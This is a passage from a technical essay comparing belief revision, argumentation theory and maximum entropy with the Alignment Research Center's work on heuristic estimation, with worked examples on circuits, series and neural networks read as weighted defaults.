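In AGM, the belief set contains 16/64 from the start. If someone then points out that both AND gates use D, the output of an earlier gate, the third and fourth postulates imply that the belief set stays the same, because it already contains that fact. The same fact led to the larger of the estimator's two corrections.

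Only one distribution makes the inputs equally likely and satisfies all six rules, so there is nothing to maximize over. But if we supply only some of these constraints, maximum entropy gives the same figure as the estimator at each stage.

| Constraints supplied | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| Each AND gate is 1 with probability 3/8 | 30/64 |
| Also, D is 1 half the time, and neither AND gate can be 1 unless D is | 12/64 |
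| The whole circuit | 16/64 |

The other accounts still fail to give 30/64 if we supply only the facts that someone has noticed and count noticing another fact as learning it, because anyone who reads the circuit has noticed all six rules. To get 30/64, we have to withhold facts that the estimator plainly has, or stop it from combining them, and none of these accounts specifies which facts to withhold.

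A defender of closure could say, as Levi did, that a belief set represents what we are committed to. On this view, we were committed to 16/64 all along, and 30/64 was a mistake. That is fair for a circuit with three inputs. But with 300 inputs, nobody can work out what they are committed to, and we still want to distinguish a reasonable estimate from a careless one.

Some researchers have proposed ways to assign probabilities to logical sentences without assuming that the reasoner knows all their consequences. According to Christiano and colleagues, these proposals mostly concern learning from examples. A reasoner that followed them wouldn't revise its probability that there are infinitely many twin primes after seeing the argument from independence. It would learn to trust such arguments only after their predictions had repeatedly come true.

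Even with partial constraints, maximum entropy doesn't always give an answer, but it does in one of Christiano and colleagues' examples. X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we treat it as zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't be negative. Maximum entropy instead gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average becomes 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think 0.81 is probably the right guess.

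Suppose we know that X has mean 0, variance 1 and a very large fourth cumulant. We can get as close as we like to the entropy of a Gaussian by putting the excess into ever rarer and more extreme values, but no distribution with these cumulants reaches it, so there is no maximum-entropy distribution. In other cases one exists, but they know of no fast way to find it.

### Evaluating only the arguments found so far

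Argument-based accounts avoid the difficulty because a conclusion can lose its justification when someone finds a new argument from the same facts. We can write the three stages of the circuit estimate as arguments:

- P: The AND gates are independent, so the answer is 30/64.
- Q: Both AND gates use D, and they are independent once we know D, so the answer is 12/64.
- R: The gates that feed them also share an input, and z₁ and z₃ differ whenever D is 1, so the answer is 16/64.

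If we say only that R attacks Q and Q attacks P, Dung's grounded set is {P, R}, which restores the discredited 30/64 alongside 16/64. Restoring the first argument was right in the vase example, because learning about the new bulb removed our only reason to doubt it. Here R corrects Q's figure of 12/64 but not Q's observation that both gates use D, so we have to separate the two. Nothing attacks the observation, so P stays defeated. ASPIC+ can represent this because its attacks target particular steps of an argument.

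One possible argument goes through all eight inputs and deduces 16/64, and no other argument can defeat it. In Pollock's terms, 16/64 is the only warranted figure, while 30/64 can be justified for someone who hasn't yet found that argument. The escape therefore depends on evaluating an incomplete set of arguments. It also means giving up Caminada and Amgoud's requirement that we accept whatever the strict rules let us derive from accepted conclusions, since we accept the rules for all six gates. The estimator's respect for proofs is a weaker requirement, because it constrains the estimate only once someone has presented the proof.

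### When a defeater has to come with a number

Noticing a correlation works like an undercutting defeater. Learning that both gates use D gives us a reason to doubt that we may multiply their probabilities. When we learn that a red lamp is shining on a vase, we can stop having an opinion about the vase's color. But an estimator must always return a number, so anyone who undercuts its estimate must also supply a new default.

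Christiano and colleagues give a series of such corrections for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers. They start by treating "x is a sum of two fourth powers" and "x is a fourth power" as independent, then revise the estimate.

| What we notice | Probability of a solution |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger of a and b is 6 | 2.3% |
| Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution | 1.4% |
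| Both kinds of number are commoner at the lower end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

The second row requires one check. If a is 6 and b is no larger, c⁴ must lie between 6⁴ = 1,296 and twice that. The only fourth power in that range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 isn't a fourth power. Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that this equation has no solution, so the true probability is 0. But each row gives a reasonable estimate for someone who has noticed only the facts listed so far.

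Pollock's rules for probabilities already provide a replacement when an estimate is defeated. The building code defeated his estimate of 0.42 for grey multi-storey buildings, and a second theorem supplied 0.525. Neither his general theory of defeat nor Dung's requires a replacement.

Withholding judgment also has a drawback here. Suppose W, X, Y and Z all average 0, but W and X have a covariance of 1, and so do Y and Z. The covariances suggest that the product WXYZ averages 1. Estimates built this way are sometimes impossible, but Christiano and colleagues reject ignoring the covariances and answering 0, because they consider the covariances a strong "prima facie" argument. They suspect that the same caution, applied consistently, would require ignoring essentially all the information we have.

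### Merging two partial arguments

Dung's definitions specify which arguments to accept, but an estimator sometimes has to combine arguments that give different answers. In the earlier example, the quantity to estimate is the total weight of all round trips through a set of towns, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its roads.

We can test their method on a case where we know the answer. Ten towns have a road in each direction between every pair. Each road has weight 1, except that roads leaving the port count double and roads entering the capital count triple, so the road from the port to the capital has weight 6. Every round trip leaves the port once and enters the capital once, so every trip has weight 6.

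| Method | Estimated weight of an average trip |
|---|---|
| Multiply the average weight of all roads ten times | 16.3 |
| Multiply the average weights of the roads leaving each town | 12.2 |
| Multiply the average weights of the roads entering each town | 7.7 |
| Merge the last two: 12.2 × 7.7 / 16.3 | 5.8 |

The first method gives too high a result because it allows trips that leave the port or enter the capital several times. The second method corrects this for the port, and the third corrects it for the capital. Merging them applies both corrections.

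In Dung's framework, the arguments for "12.2" and "7.7" attack each other because their conclusions contradict. The grounded set contains neither argument, and each preferred set contains one. But the right answer is below both figures, so we can't get it by choosing one or averaging them. The Nixon diamond is a poor model for this case because each argument contains a correction that the other lacks. Pollock's Y-function is a better model because it combines two test results of 40 percent into 80 percent.

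The method works less well when some roads have negative weights. Christiano and colleagues then estimate the totals for positive and negative trips separately and subtract, which can produce a large relative error if the two totals are nearly equal.

### Outputs we have seen and outputs we haven't

The mechanistic requirement forbids an inference that Pollock derived from the statistical syllogism. If 980 of 1,000 sampled inputs give an output of 1, he would infer that about 98 percent of all inputs do. The Alignment Research Center forbids such inferences about any object, including parts of the network and complicated quantities calculated from it. For example, if two units are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated on the rest.

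The random-worlds method has a similar restriction built in. It treated sampled and unsampled birds as unrelated, so even when 90 percent of sampled birds flew, it still gave Tweety a probability of 1/2 of flying. This was a defect in a theory of learning from experience, but a mechanistic estimator is required to behave this way.

Christiano and colleagues compare mechanistic estimation to reasoning forward from causes to effects, and sampling to reasoning backward from effects to a cause we haven't identified. Reasoning forward is appealing in the Yale shooting problem but falls short in the murder mystery, where we infer that the gun was loaded because Fred is dead. A mechanistic estimator may not reason from outputs to causes like that.

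The requirement doesn't exclude every use of the statistical syllogism. Pollock's argument for independence starts from a count of all triples of subsets, not from a sample, and concludes that a particular triple is probably typical. We can likewise presume that a network is typical of those with random weights until someone points out structure in it. We can do so without assuming anything about how untested inputs resemble tested ones.

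### Arguments chosen to mislead

When we reason from a sample, we have to consider how it was chosen. With a mechanistic estimator we don't, because a term adds the same amount to a sum no matter who chose it. But this means someone can manipulate the estimate by choosing which terms we see. Suppose we want the sum of 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1, with no pattern to the signs. We estimate 0, and the true sum is typically within about 100 of that. But if someone shows us only the +1s, our estimate rises to about 5,000.

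Christiano and colleagues show that infinite sums can be worse. Suppose the xth term is 1/x^(2/3), with a plus or minus sign that follows no pattern. The sum is almost certainly finite, with a typical size of about 1.9, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity. However many terms we have seen, someone can still push our estimate as high or as low as they like by choosing which terms to show us next.

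Hearing both sides doesn't solve this. Suppose a third of the terms are 2/x^(2/3) and the rest are −1/x^(2/3), and two debaters take turns revealing one term each. Positive terms are rarer but larger, so each exchange favors the debater who wants a high estimate. After a million turns each, the estimate is about 59, although the true sum has a typical size of 2.7.

Knowing limits on the answer doesn't solve it either. In their last example, the answer must lie between −1 and 1, because anything below −1 counts as −1 and anything above 1 counts as 1. Someone reveals terms of the original series until they add up to less than −100. The remaining terms are very unlikely to make up the difference, so we estimate nearly −1. They then reveal enough positive terms to bring the total above 100, so we estimate nearly 1, and they can repeat this forever.

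This is a problem for Pollock's idea of warrant, which is what we would still be justified in believing after all possible relevant reasoning. Riemann showed that when the positive and negative terms of a series each add up to infinity, the sum depends on the order in which we add them. Considering all the arguments therefore doesn't determine an estimate unless we also fix their order, and a heuristic estimator isn't supposed to depend on order.

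In Dung's terms, the swings form an infinite chain in which each argument attacks the one before. If we stop the chain at any point, nothing attacks the last argument, so the grounded set alternates as the estimate does. The whole chain has an empty grounded set and two preferred sets, one containing the arguments for 1 and the other those for −1. An estimator must still return a number, even though a sceptic can accept neither set.

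For a human reasoner, the obvious defeater is that the person choosing the arguments wanted a high estimate. A heuristic estimator can't use this defeater, because it receives the arguments without any information about who chose them or why. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that we would need to account for this selection before trusting estimates based on other people's arguments. They think the failures to converge occur only for badly behaved quantities, but they don't know how to define such quantities.

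"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" also conjectures that, for a suitable estimator, no argument can permanently drive the probability of a true statement to zero, because some further argument will raise it again. This is stronger than anything the earlier accounts assume, since they allow "birds fly" to fail for Tweety without any reason that we could have found by thinking. The Alignment Research Center pursues the related idea that behavior we wouldn't predict heuristically must have a structural reason. In Pollock's terms, this would mean that every badly mistaken presumption of independence has an undercutter.

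The evidence comes from mathematical practice. In 1853 Chebyshev observed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians could not explain this for decades, but they now have a heuristic argument for it. The conjecture is only interesting for an estimator that is reasonable in other ways, because one that always followed the longest argument could satisfy it trivially.

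### Reading a network as a set of defaults

So far, the defaults have been presumptions that someone makes about a network. Other researchers treat the network itself as a set of defaults.

Around 2001, Hannes Leitgeb studied inhibition nets, in which one unit can excite another and a third can block the connection between them. Suppose "bird" excites "flies", and "penguin" blocks that connection. Switching on "bird" then switches on "flies" unless "penguin" is also on. Leitgeb showed that inferences in these nets obey some of the core rules, including cautious monotonicity. The blocking connection is an undercutter, since it stops an inference without supporting the opposite conclusion. A modeler designs these nets by hand, so they don't show how to interpret a trained net.

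Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, developed a reading that applies to trained networks. They give each default a positive or negative weight that represents its plausibility. In one example, typical birds have wings (+50), have feathers (+50) and fly (+20), while typical penguins are birds (+100), are black (+50) and fly (−70). Reddy and Opus both have wings and feathers. Reddy is a red bird that flies. Opus doesn't fly, and is a bird to degree 0.8 and black to degree 0.8.

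| | Score as a bird | Score as a penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy | 50 + 50 + 20 = 120 | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Opus | 50 + 50 = 100 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 120 |

Reddy is the more typical bird and Opus is the more typical penguin. Each class has its own typicality ordering, whereas the ranked models described earlier use one ordering for everything.

To translate a network, we treat each unit as a class. An input belongs to the class to the degree that it activates the unit, so the class's typical members are the inputs that activate the unit most. A connection from unit h to unit i becomes the default "typical members of i are members of h", with the connection's weight. An input's score for class i is then the weighted sum that unit i computes. Suppose we also require the input's degree of membership in class i to equal unit i's activation function applied to that sum. Then the interpretations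 that satisfy all the defaults are the network's stationary states, in which each unit's output agrees with its inputs.

*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) applies a similar idea to self-organizing maps, which are grids of units that learn to group similar inputs together. An input is more typical of a category the closer it is to the units that represent it, relative to how closely those units match the category's known members. We can then check a default such as "typical horses have tails" on a given set of inputs. The result describes how the network treats those inputs, but a mechanistic estimator couldn't extend it to others.

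Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, covered every possible input instead. They translated the weighted defaults into an answer set program and ran it on two small trained networks. One had three hidden units, one output and 17 binary inputs describing a robot's features. It had learned to accept robots with a red jacket or with a head and body of the same shape. With activations rounded to the nearest fifth, the program proved that all typical members of the output class satisfied this rule. The proof also succeeded with coarser and finer rounding, each time in under ten seconds.

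The result depends on which robots count as "typical". With the coarsest rounding, an output above 0.5 counts as 1, so the rule holds for every robot the program treats as accepted. With rounding to fifths, the typical robots are only those whose output rounds to the highest value that any robot reaches. The proof does not show in either case that the network accepts every robot that satisfies the rule.

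### The cost of exact answers

Giordano and Theseider Dupré showed that checking such a default is no higher than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level of propositional default logic. In *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases*, Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2023) showed that it is easier. For each value on the activation scale, their method asks whether any input activates the unit that strongly, and whether any such input breaks the default. The default holds if no input breaks it at the highest value that some input reaches. A solver for NP problems can answer all these questions separately. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a substantially easier general method is unlikely.

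The earlier program already struggled with networks of 20 binary inputs and 150 connections. Alviano and colleagues tested improved versions on networks with two hidden layers and random weights. They asked one question about each network, with a 30-minute limit.

| Units | Connections | Solved with 5 activation values | Solved with 10 activation values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 580 | 90% | 40% |
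| 100 | 2,360 | 60% | 50% |
| 200 | 9,520 | 70% | 50% |
| 400 | 38,240 | 60% | 50% |

These results are from the better of two versions, tested on ten networks of each size. It is impressive that size mattered so little, since the largest networks have 80 inputs, with far too many combinations to list. But the networks had random weights, so the results don't show how the method would perform on trained networks of this size. The first phase of the Alignment Research Center's estimation contest used networks with about two million weights, which was feasible partly because entrants needed only approximate averages. A default about typical inputs is a different kind of claim from an average, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

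### Networks as argument graphs

*From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) connects the same construction to gradual argumentation, in which an argument has a degree of strength instead of just being accepted or rejected. Each unit becomes an argument, each connection with a positive weight becomes support, and each connection with a negative weight becomes an attack. The strengths that satisfy the resulting equations are again the stationary states of the network. Giordano notes that others had already found related connections between argumentation and neural networks.

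In a network without loops, each input determines one set of strengths, since we can calculate them layer by layer. Similarly, a Dung framework without cycles has one extension. The graph therefore shows precisely how the network reaches its output for a particular input, including which units raised the output and which lowered it.

It explains less about why the network behaves as it does in general. The largest network that Alviano and colleagues tested becomes 38,240 defaults, one for each connection, and its hidden units become unnamed classes. The rule about robots is much shorter, but it summarizes the network's behavior without describing the mechanism behind it. Checking every robot would also prove the rule. Christiano and colleagues count such an exhaustive proof as an explanation, but a bad one, because it leaves us wondering why every case happened to work out. They tentatively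 suggest judging an explanation by how expected it makes the behavior, minus a penalty for its length.

An argument graph can also leave out the relation that matters most for an estimate. In the earlier tiny network, two units respond to opposite signs of the same input, and a final unit comes on only if both are on. In the graph, both units support the final one and neither attacks the other. The estimate fell from ¼ to 0 because the two units are never on together. No single connection represents that fact, so we have to compare the weights of two connections to find it.
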